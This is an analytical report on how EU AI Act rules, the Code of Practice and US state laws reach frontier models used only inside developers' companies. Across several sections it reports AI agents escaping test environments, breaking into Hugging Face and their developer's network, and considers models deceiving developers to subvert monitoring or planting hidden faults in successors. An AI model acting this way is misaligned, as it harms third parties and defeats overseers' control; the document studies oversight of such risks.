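Article 52 requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". Developers allocate computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before training starts. In the example, the notification is due 13 days before training begins. It must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used. The guidelines do not list the model's intended uses among the required information, so the Commission may learn that a large model is coming but not that staff will use it for research.

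A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting training compute throughout the model's lifecycle. If it planned for 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and later used another 1.5 × 10^24 to improve the model, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25 and it would have to notify the Commission, even if the extra training happened after release. If the developer fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model and may fine the developer.

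If a developer contests the model's classification in its notification, its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The developer cannot obtain an exception by citing safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that its provider must manage. By the same logic, a developer could not avoid the upper tier by promising that only vetted staff would use the model.

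The duty to notify before training is harder to apply when a developer has not decided whether to release the model. A company legally becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market, so a duty that applies before training must also bind a company that only intends to do so. The European Commission describes the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market", which supports this reading. But this reading also gives developers a reason to postpone the decision, or at least to avoid recording it. The Commission could respond by using developers' budgets and launch plans as evidence that they intend to sell the model.

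The Code also requires a developer to have a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it assesses and reduces systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the developer must take into account the models it is developing, selling or using. A developer that notified on 29 December would have to confirm the framework by 26 January and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. In the framework, the developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have already reached. The AI Office would get a forecast of when more dangerous models will arrive, but no test results for the one in training.

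The guidelines are slightly inconsistent about when the upper-tier duties begin. They require risk assessment throughout the lifecycle, which starts on 11 January in the example, but they also apply the upper-tier duties from the moment a model meets the conditions for that tier, which is 31 January. The gap makes little practical difference for a model this large, but it could be more than a year for a model that crosses the threshold through later improvements.

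### Internal use of a checkpoint

The general duties of Article 55 continue when staff start using the model on 12 April, but neither Article 53 nor Article 55 adds a duty at that point. Under the guidelines, more thorough risk assessment may be necessary "before key decisions in the lifecycle". Giving engineers an agent with access to the company's code is plausibly such a decision, but the Commission gives no examples.

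The Code is more specific, and its Measure 1.2 requires developers to run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose and justify in their frameworks. The suggested triggers include wider user access and new affordances, meaning what the model can do with its tools and permissions. A developer could therefore schedule a test for the day staff first get access, or choose a trigger based on training compute and run no test that day.

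Measure 4.2 is the strongest provision on internal use. Signatories may proceed with "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The Code's glossary, which Pistillo quotes, defines "use" as use "by the Signatory or other actors", so the measure covers use by the developer's own staff.

Measure 1.2 requires a full risk assessment only before market placement and when certain later changes undermine the developer's case for safety, so a developer could argue that lighter tests are enough for the decision in April. But Measure 4.1 requires that decision to take account of the identified and analysed risks, so passing one automated test is not enough. By its own terms, the Code should also be interpreted in a way that helps assess and reduce systemic risk. This favours a serious assessment before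 staff depend on the model, though the Code does not clearly require the full process at that point.

The developer must consider, among other things, the risks of automated AI research. According to Pistillo, Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the sources of systemic risk, and recital 110 of the Act mentions risks from models training other models. Neither passage prohibits using models this way. But if the checkpoint can do much of the work of training its successor, the developer has to examine what could go wrong and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

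Signatories must track and report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle. An initial report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The time runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July 2026, so the five-day limit would have given it until 25 July to report.

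The warnings inside OpenAI in May and June would probably not have triggered that reporting deadline. Under the Code, near misses are grounds for reviewing the framework or the Model Report and background for later incident reports, but there is no deadline for reporting them separately. The AI Office would therefore have received the same information under the Code's incident rules at about the same time as OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

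Security duties also apply before release. The developer must protect the model against outsiders and insiders until it securely deletes the model's parameters or publishes them, and may increase protection in stages as the model becomes more capable. The Code exempts models that are less capable than one already available for public download, so a checkpoint more capable than every public model would not be exempt.

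### Release and later versions

The technical documentation due on release covers how the developer trained and tested the model, so the developer needs records from the months when only it had access. The copyright policy applies throughout the model's lifecycle, including those months.

The Code's Model Report, in which the developer explains why it considers the systemic risks acceptable, must also describe how the developer has already used the model internally, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models (Measure 7.1). For example, if a developer began using a checkpoint in April to help train a successor and submitted the report in July, the AI Office would learn of that use in July.

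Measure 7.3 requires a high-level plan for developing the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models for that purpose. The plan could reveal a model that the developer never intends to sell but uses to improve the one on the market. The AI Office would then have a concrete reason to ask about that internal model, even though there might still be no separate report on it.

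After release, the developer must update the report when its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The European Commission says further training, new tools and changed uses may be reasons for an update. If the developer deliberately makes such a change to the version on the market, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the change. It must also update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with exceptions for models that have not changed, for safer models and for developers that will release a more capable model within a month.

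### The timing of the Model Report

In the example, staff use the checkpoint for more than eleven weeks before the Model Report is due. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes a real case in which Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A report submitted at release cannot help a supervisor prevent an accident during the preceding weeks of internal use.

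If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may submit the full report up to 15 business days late. It must immediately provide an interim report that gives its reasons for proceeding and describes any material changes to the risk landscape. The interim report need not include the Measure 7.1 account of the model's use in developing other models, so the AI Office might not receive that information until about three weeks after release.

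A defender of the Code can point out that the AI Office already has the notification and the framework by then, and can learn about serious incidents earlier. The Model Report on the developer's previous model may also have described plans to improve it. This is a fair answer for a company that releases models often, but it is less convincing when the next model comes from a new training run, because a six-month plan for improving the old model does not have to describe the new one.

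Kwon and Casper similarly object that, for models that stay in-house, the AI Office mainly sees the framework, which describes general processes, and not a detailed report on the model itself. That is true even if the Act covers the model, unless the Commission treats internal use as market placement. The report would then be due by the first qualifying use.

### Who decides what is material

Developers often improve an internal model in many small steps. A developer must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier justification "has been materially undermined". Kwon and Casper object that the developer makes this judgement and could call each small improvement immaterial. If weekly changes each raised a model's score on some task by 2%, the score would be about 67% higher after 26 weeks.

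The Code's wording gives the AI Office a good answer to this. The test is whether the justification in the developer's last report still holds. Today's model should therefore be compared with the model in that report, so the small steps add up. The six-month update would catch some cases in which a developer overlooked the cumulative change, but only for models on the market.

The developer still decides how to measure the change and which risk tiers to use. Kwon and Casper warn that the developer could describe its internal environment as low-risk and accept weaker safeguards there. Commitment 8 offers a partial check inside the company. In the arrangement the Code presumes sufficient, the executive who monitors systemic risk must not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives practical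 recommendations on dividing these roles. A separate risk officer can object when a research team calls every change minor, but still works for the same company.

### The same model or a new one

Suppose the developer uses its model to help build a successor in August 2027. If it trains the successor from scratch in a new large run, the successor is a new model and needs its own notification. If it instead continues training the old model, the result counts as the same model under the guidelines, however much it improves.

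Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) concludes that further development by the original provider is "never a new model". Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) more cautiously advises providers to consider whether a significant change has produced a new model. Orrick's reading fits the guidelines better, but under recital 97 models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models", and the recital does not limit this to changes by other companies.

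The guidelines do set a limit for other companies. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP here. The original developer could spend six times that amount on further training and it would still count as the same model. Compute is also an imperfect guide, since Technology's Legal Edge reports cases in which fine-tuning with far less than a third of the original compute quickly changed what a model could do.

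Some techniques don't fit either description. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another, and in merging, the developer combines the parameters of several models. The European Commission cites both as reasons to understand "model" broadly. It does not explain which lifecycle a merged model belongs to if the original models came from separate training runs.

The broad approach helps a supervisor when a developer sells one version of a model and keeps a stronger version in-house. If both versions count as the same model, that model is already on the market, and the lifecycle duties extend to the internal version. Measure 7.1 requires the Model Report to describe the versions the developer uses as well as those it sells. This would include a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. The legal position of OpenAI's prototype could depend on whether it came from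 the same pre-training run as GPT-5.6 Sol.

A developer could use product law to resist this conclusion. The Blue Guide allows regulators to treat a product as new after important changes to its "original performance, purpose or type", and the guidelines quote this passage when discussing modifications by other companies. If a greatly improved internal version is a new product, its developer has not yet placed it on the market. The Commission could reply that, unlike most product rules, the Act's duties for models apply throughout a model's lifecycle. That reply is reasonable, but it rests on recitals and non-binding guidelines, and a court might instead apply the Blue Guide to a version that has little in common with the one on sale.

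### Developers outside the Code

The Code binds only developers that sign it. A non-signatory has not promised to stop using a model with unacceptable risks or to report how it used one model to develop another. Kwon and Casper note that the Code applies only to models already within the Act's scope, so signing it does not extend the Act to other models.

However, Articles 52, 53 and 55 bind every provider. Non-signatories must show that they have other adequate means of complying, and the European Commission's list of documents it receives includes reports on how they intend to comply. The Commission can compare those plans with the Code. It would have a strong case against a plan that started risk assessment on release day, because Article 55 covers risks from development and recital 114 extends the duty to the model's entire lifecycle.

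The AI Office would have a weaker case for demanding every detail in Measure 7.1 from a non-signatory. Such a developer could assess the risks of its internal research thoroughly without volunteering an account of that research in the Code's format. It could also argue that Article 55 obliges it to reduce unacceptable risks but not necessarily to stop using the model in the meantime. But if continued use were itself the source of the risk, a pause might be the only adequate way to reduce it.

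### Systemic risk without customers

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the Union market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The definition also requires that the harm "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which normally runs from the developer through other companies to users.

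A developer could argue that a model in internal use poses no such risk because it has no reach, no customers and no value chain. The argument works for harms that affect only the developer, such as a checkpoint deleting the developer's own test data.

It works less well for theft, cyberattacks and faults that pass to later models. The definition treats reach and foreseeable harm as alternatives, so a model without customers can still qualify. It also requires only that harm *can* spread. An agent that breaks into a company hosting other developers' models could affect many products at once. A checkpoint that introduces a hidden fault into its successor could affect every company that later builds on that successor. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a model need not be on sale to have them.

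The link to the Union is easiest to show when the developer plans to release the affected model there. It is harder to show for a successor that stays in California, because the Commission would have to establish a foreseeable effect on the Union market through the model's theft or escape, or through another product. Even if automated research is mentioned as a source of risk, the developer would still have to find, or the Commission demonstrate, a plausible path from that research to serious harm in the Union.

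## What the AI Office and its units may do today

The Commission can act only through its legal powers, even if it can trace a plausible path from in-house research to harm in the Union. These powers range from requesting information to imposing fines when a model is on sale, but most of them depend on whether the developer is legally the model's "provider" if it is used only in-house.

### The source of the mandate

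The Commission created the AI Office by a Decision of 24 January 2024, some months before the legislators adopted the AI Act, and placed it in the directorate-general responsible for digital policy. Article 3(47), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office in the Act as a reference to the Commission. It therefore makes no legal difference that some provisions give a power to "the AI Office" and others to "the Commission".

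The AI Office's power over companies comes from Article 88 of the Act, whose text is in RGPD's *Article 88*. The article gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V", the chapter on general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust this work to the Office. A decision that organises the Commission's own staff cannot oblige a company to do anything. Article 64 only requires the Commission to develop the Union's expertise in AI through the Office, and the member states to facilitate the Office's tasks.

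An Irish or French authority therefore cannot investigate a developer for breaking the rules on models. It can ask the Commission to investigate if that is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own tasks. If Chapter V does not cover an in-house model, no authority has a mandate over the model under that chapter.

### The units

The Office's units have no legal powers of their own. Their staff can study a model and draft a request to its developer, but the request is legally an act of the Commission, so a company challenging it would have to sue the Commission.

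In May 2026 the European Commission's *European AI Office* listed six units and two advisers. Two of the units are central to supervising internal deployment. When the Commission presented the Office's structure in May 2024, it assigned the Regulation and Compliance unit to coordinate with member states on applying the Act and to contribute to investigations and sanctions. The AI Safety unit was to identify systemic risks from very capable models, possible mitigations, and testing methods.

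A case about internal use would presumably need both units. The AI Safety unit could judge what the model can do and whether the developer has isolated it well enough, while the Regulation and Compliance unit would have to establish that the Act applies and prepare the formal steps.

The other four units mostly promote AI or put it to use. Excellence in AI and Robotics supports research, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination encourages investment and adoption, and AI for Societal Good works on applications such as weather modelling. The Commission later added the AI in Health and Life Science unit. One of the advisers deals with international affairs. The other is the lead scientific adviser, whose role is to support the testing and evaluation of models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

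### Powers over models

The table summarises the Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models.

| Power | Legal test | What the Commission can obtain | Link to the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (Article 89) | Necessary for supervision | Knowledge of how providers comply, including through complaints | Covers providers of general-purpose models |
| Panel alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel has reason to suspect a risk or an unclassified systemic-risk model | A reasoned warning that can start an investigation | None stated |
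| Information request (Article 91) | Necessary for assessing compliance | Documents and other information | Addressed to the provider of the model concerned |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | Access to the model, including source code | Addressed to the provider of the model concerned |
| Measures (Article 93) | Necessary and appropriate, with a stricter test for mitigation | Compliance, mitigation or limits on supply | Addressed to providers |
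| Fines (Article 101) | Intentional or negligent breach | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only providers |

Suppose a developer sells one model in the Union (the public model) and has built a stronger one in a separate training run (the internal model). Only its own engineers use the internal model, and some of them work in Dublin. The developer is clearly the provider of the public model. It is the provider of the internal model only if its own use counts as placing that model on the market. The Commission's view is that some such uses do count, but this is not settled.

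Article 89 allows the Office to monitor whether providers comply with the Act and follow the Code of Practice. The Office can therefore examine whether a signatory keeps its promises about internal use, at least for models within the scope of the Act. The article does not itself oblige the developer to answer questions.

Companies that have built an AI system on somebody else's model also have a right to complain, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Nobody outside the developer builds on the internal model, so nobody has a right to complain about it. The Office also has a whistleblower tool, which Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* describes as a confidential channel for technology workers. This tool is more useful here, because employees may be the only people who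 have seen the model.

**Alerts.** The scientific panel is a group of independent experts who support enforcement of the Act. It may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier. The alert must give reasons and the provider's point of contact. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission can use its other powers to investigate.

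Article 90 does not require a model to be on sale before the scientific panel can issue an alert about it, so the panel could warn the Office about an internal model if it knew about it. But an alert does not widen the Commission's other powers, so the Commission would still have to show that it may question the developer about that model.

**Information requests.** Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask the provider of "the general-purpose AI model concerned" for the documentation the Act requires and for any other information needed to assess the provider's compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The provider must supply the information. Its lawyers may do so on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

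A developer could refuse to answer questions about the internal model by arguing that it is not that model's provider. The Commission can instead rely on the developer's duty to protect its public model and that model's physical infrastructure against attack. If both models are stored on the same network, an internal agent that breaks into the network also threatens the public model, so the Commission needs to ask about the agent to check compliance on the public model. The July incident fits this description fairly well, since OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own internal network as well as Hugging Face.

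The Commission could also ask the developer whether it has placed any other model on the market without giving notice. That question concerns compliance with the Act, and the developer could not answer it properly without explaining how it uses the internal model. A company that sells no models in the Union could object that Article 91 does not apply to it.

The Commission may also seek information through the scientific panel, though this route is less obvious. If the panel makes a substantiated request, the Commission may seek information from "*a* provider of a general-purpose AI model" where this is necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks. The wording does not require a suspected breach or limit the information to models that the provider has placed on the market. The panel's tasks include watching for systemic risks, so it could plausibly have the Commission ask a company that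 sells one model about the risks of another. The developer would reply that the panel's tasks cannot reach further than the Act itself. No court has decided the point, but the argument for the broader reading is stronger than it first appears because it relies on an article rather than a recital.

**Evaluations.** After consulting the AI Board, the Office may evaluate a model on either of two grounds in the European Commission's *Article 92*. The first is to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if its answers to the Office's information requests were insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at Union level from a model in the upper tier, "in particular" after an alert from the panel. The second ground requires neither an earlier information request nor a suspected breach, and "in particular" means that the Office need not wait for an alert.

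The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. An implementing regulation on EUR-Lex sets out the details. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The investigation of systemic risk looks well suited to an internal model because the upper tier depends on a model's capabilities, not its sales. But Article 92 requires the *provider* to give access, so the developer could raise the same objection as before. An evaluation through an interface is also limited in practice, because it can show that the model is good at breaking into computers but not what its agents did on the company's network last month. To find that out, the Office would have to request logs, incident records and the engineers' messages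 under Article 91.

Before requesting access to a model, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal testing, safeguards and other procedures. This is the closest Articles 91 to 93 come to addressing internal deployment. A dialogue is much quicker than an evaluation, but the Office can't use it to force a provider to reveal anything.

None of these three articles gives the Office a right to enter a developer's premises in a case about a model. The Office can ask questions and demand documents and access to the model, but it has to rely on the developer to search its own records.

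**Fines.** A provider risks a fine if it intentionally or negligently breaks the rules on models, fails to answer a request or answers it misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a measure under Article 93. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

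Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that manufacturers have under the EU's market surveillance law. The Commission must give reasons for its measures and normally allow at least ten working days for a response, though it can act first in urgent cases. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer could therefore argue at several stages, before paying any fine, that the Act does not cover its internal model.

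### Whether the Office could stop in-house use

The most drastic measure in the European Commission's *Article 93* is a request to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that ignores this request can be fined.

Each part of this measure concerns supply to others. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so a court would have to adapt the definitions to models. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The internal model is not in any supply chain, and its developer already has it. Even if the Commission found the public model too dangerous to sell and had it withdrawn, the developer's engineers could go on using it.

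The Commission could try to avoid this result by extending its view that some internal uses place a model on the market. If giving a model to engineers for an essential process makes it available on the market, then a power to restrict making it available should cover that use too. The argument is logical, but it depends entirely on the Commission's contested reading. The restriction would also apply only to use in the Union, so engineers in California could keep using the model after their colleagues in Dublin had to stop.

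Article 93(1)(b) is more promising. It allows the Commission to request "mitigation measures" where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level. It does not mention the market or list the permitted measures. The Commission could ask the developer to disconnect the model from the internet, remove its access to certain servers, monitor its actions more closely or give fewer employees access to it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin whom Soares interviewed, suggests that regulators clarify which measures they could require, and mentions limits on internet access as a possibility.

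It is less certain that mitigation could include an order to stop using the model altogether. A developer would argue that mitigating a risk means reducing it, and that the legislators dealt with prohibitions separately in point (c) and limited them to the market. The Commission could answer that the two points serve different purposes, since only point (b) requires an evaluation. It could add that Article 55 covers risks from developing and using a model, and that for some models the only effective way to reduce the risk may be to switch them off temporarily. I expect a court would accept a temporary stop tied to a specific danger, such as an unrepaired test environment, more readily than an indefinite ban.

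The bigger weakness of point (b) is that it is slow. The Commission must first complete an evaluation, which means consulting the AI Board, requesting access, waiting for it and testing the model. OpenAI stopped all use of its prototype five days after linking it to the Hugging Face intrusion, and no formal evaluation could have been completed in that time. Requests under Article 93(1)(a) are faster because they need no evaluation. However, they can only enforce Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and authorised representatives. Point (a) does not cover Article 55, which contains the duties to assess systemic risk and protect the model. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking Article 55, but only after the breach has happened.

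Binding commitments may be the best tool for supervising internal use. If, during a structured dialogue, the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to mitigate a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A developer might promise to isolate its tests and report every escape within a day. The developer would avoid a dispute about whether the AI Act covers the model, and the Commission would get an enforceable promise about a model it might not otherwise have been able to regulate. This works only if the developer wants to settle.

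### Powers over AI systems

The original Act also gave the Office a mandate over certain AI systems, and the AI Omnibus extended that mandate and made it exclusive. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, only the Office supervises systems based on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, regulated products and the administration of justice. The Office supervises deployers of the systems it oversees only if they are the provider or belong to the provider's group.

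Article 75 covers systems "developed" by the provider of the model, and does not require the provider to offer them to anyone. The Commission's announcement had left some doubt about tools only for staff, because it described systems "offered by" the provider. Under Article 75, the Office seems to have authority to supervise an internal coding agent that a developer built on its own model and put into service for its engineers in Dublin. That authority seems to extend to the Dublin subsidiary if it is the deployer.

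A developer could still argue that its internal model is not legally a general-purpose model, because Article 3(63) excludes models used for research and development before market placement. If that were right, the Office would lose its exclusive competence, and the Irish authorities would supervise the coding agent but have no powers over the model.

The Office has powers over AI systems that it lacks over models. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* lists remote and on-site inspections among them, and inspectors can interview people about the subject of the investigation, according to Mondaq. During the negotiations, the member states gave inspectors powers comparable to those in competition law, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. Under *Article 75c*, the Office can impose periodic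 penalty payments on a company that refuses an inspection or ignores an information request made by decision.

The Office can stop the in-house use of a system. Article 75 requires it to notify the national authority before it prohibits or restricts a system "being made available or put into service", and putting into service includes supply for a company's own use. An order against a coding agent would stop engineers from using the model through that agent, but not through another.

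But the Office can use these powers only to enforce the duties that apply to the system, and few apply to a system that is not high-risk. The bans on certain AI practices apply to every system. A developer may not, for example, use AI to infer its employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The transparency rules require developers of some systems to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, and to put machine-readable marks on generated content. Neither set of rules covers an agent that leaves its test environment. The Office therefore could not inspect a developer's building because the agent broke into another company, though it might be able to do so if the agent's reports lacked the required marks.

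By contrast, an internal tool that ranks job applicants or evaluates employees falls under employment, one of the high-risk areas. From 2 December 2027 its provider will have to manage the tool's risks, keep documentation and report serious incidents, and under the amended Article 75 those reports will go to the AI Office. These duties will apply to the tool itself, and an inspector examining it has no general power to investigate the research agents that run on the same model.

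If a national authority has well-founded reasons to suspect that a provider has broken the Act with a system the Office supervises, it can ask the Office to look into the matter. The Office must say within four months whether it will use its powers, and give its reasons if it will not.

### The information requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler and on 29 August according to Mondaq. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week, and 29 August was a Saturday. Mätzler is also closer to the events, because his firm represents model providers. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Henna Virkkunen published on the weekend of 29 August, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE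 réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions.

On 1 September the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies about safety and security and about copyright. It did not name them. Mondaq gives the same number for the copyright requests alone, which went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the Office's informal dialogues. It is therefore unclear how many companies received questions about safety and security. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55.

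The legal form of the requests is slightly puzzling. They were titled "Simple request for information", a term also used in the new rules on AI systems. Under those rules, a company need not answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer. Article 91 has no such category for models. It states that the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Mondaq lists ignoring a request among the grounds for a fine. A developer would therefore have been unwise to treat a reply as optional because of the title.

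According to Mondaq's summary, the Office asked how companies protect their models against "physical, human and AI-related risks". Human risks presumably include employees who steal or misuse a model, and AI-related risks could include a model that attacks its developer's own systems. The security questions matter for internal use because a company keeps its models on the same premises, and often on the same networks, before and after release. The monitoring questions concerned only models already on the market, whereas the warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June came from monitoring inside the company.

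Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was reviewing the replies by October and that the recipients included Chinese companies. On 14 October Euronews reported that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying that report, says the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said these requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August requests covered the same subjects, so the two rounds may overlap.

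Formal requests also help the Office meet a condition for evaluating models. Before evaluating a model to check compliance, the Office must find the information gathered under Article 91 insufficient, and documents that a company volunteers may not count as such information. The additional questions of 6 November may serve the same purpose. By December the Commission had published no finding against either company, although Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings.

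### The Commission's position on unreleased models

In September the Commission told Soares that providers' duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model". Virkkunen has also said that the rules cover a model's lifecycle, and the Commission takes the same position in its guidelines. This does not fit well with the official's earlier statement that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing.

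In May 2026 OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit the incident report that the Act required. The Commission evidently thinks that a duty to report can apply to an incident that began in a test. This does not show that it claims the same for a model with no connection to the market, since its position would be easier to defend if the tested models were versions of one that OpenAI sells.

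Experts disagree about how far the powers extend. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing, and that using the powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Office has the legal powers it needs, because it can obtain access to models, evaluate them, require mitigation and have dangerous ones recalled. But even he describes the recall power as applying to models "placed on the EU market". Pandit sees a problem even with those models, because a provider can tell the regulator it has shut down the model in question and is using a different one.

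## Laws that already supervise use inside the firm

The AI Office has difficulties with internal models mostly because EU legislators tied the duties for general-purpose models to market placement. Legislators elsewhere have chosen other triggers. Three American states now have AI laws that explicitly mention internal use, and the EU itself has long supervised work that stays inside a laboratory, hospital or bank.

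### Three state laws that name internal use

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amended version as closer to California's law than the original was. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day as New York's act, but some of its duties, including an annual audit, start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

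All three laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so use by a developer's own staff is not deployment. But most of the duties concerning internal use do not depend on deployment. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a general-purpose model for which it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York uses the same two tests. Neither test depends on what happens to the model after training, so a model that its developer never intends to release can still be subject to both laws.

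The compute threshold in the California and New York laws is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 4.0 × 10^25 operations falls in the AI Act's upper tier but outside both state laws. The revenue test also makes some of a developer's duties depend indirectly on the market. A company with rich investors and no customers could train one of the world's largest models, use it only for its own research, and not count as a "large" developer. It would have to report serious incidents, but it would not have to give the state an account of its internal use.

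Large developers must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and must cover the protection of unreleased models from theft. It must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or deciding to "use it extensively internally".

In the California and New York laws, the word "extensively" appears only in the provision on reviewing safeguards. Kwon and Casper fairly object that neither state defines it, which leaves it unclear when development turns into regulated use. This affects less of the law than they suggest, because the duties to manage risks from internal use and to report on them have no such qualifier. A developer therefore cannot avoid those duties by describing its use as limited.

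Every three months, a large developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". In California, a developer may choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the state office must agree to the new schedule.

The word "any" weakens this duty, because a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. The legislators seem to have known this, since a California State Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of risk assessments for internally used models among the changes to the bill. The duty to assess is now indirect. The developer must describe in its framework how it assesses these risks, and it breaks the law if it does not do what it described. A vague framework therefore leads to few assessments and short summaries. New York's wording gives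 a regulator slightly more to work with, since the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while a framework in California must describe how the developer "approaches" it.

### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion would count

Both laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and to state in the report whether the incident was connected with internal use. California allows 15 days from discovery, and New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If the July intrusion had been such an incident under both laws, and the time had run from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face, the reports would have been due on 4 August in California and 23 July in New York.

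But the intrusion probably does not meet the definition, which has four parts:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

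A "catastrophic" risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Nobody was hurt in July, and the known damage at Hugging Face was far below that amount. The fourth part requires no actual harm, but it excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI could argue that it was testing how well its agents could hack. A state lawyer could answer that the test was not designed to make the agents deceive OpenAI, but would then have to show that the agents had deceived the company and not merely found a way out.

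California's and New York's laws apply to internal use, but their reporting thresholds are so high that the best-documented accident with an internal model might not meet them. The EU's Code of Practice does better for the models it covers, because its five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applies even if nobody is injured.

### What the states can verify

California's summaries and incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), both companies and the public can report incidents. The agency must review developers' incident reports, but the act gives it no power to demand the assessment behind a summary, test a model or visit a developer. Kwon and Casper make the same criticism of New York's law.

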